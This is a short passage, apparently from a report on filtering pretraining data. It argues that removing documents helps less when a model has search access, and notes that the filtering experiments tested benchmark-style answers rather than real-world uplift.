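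The benefit of removing a document depends partly on how easily the model can find it again. Filtering out specific facts that anyone could find online can be useful if the model has no search tool, but it achieves much less if the model has unrestricted search. In that case, the filter matters mainly for information that is hard to find or that a model cannot understand without earlier training. None of the filtering experiments measured this directly. They tested multiple-choice answers, short written answers and text prediction, not whether a person with a filtered model, a search tool and several weeks would make less progress than a person with an unfiltered one.
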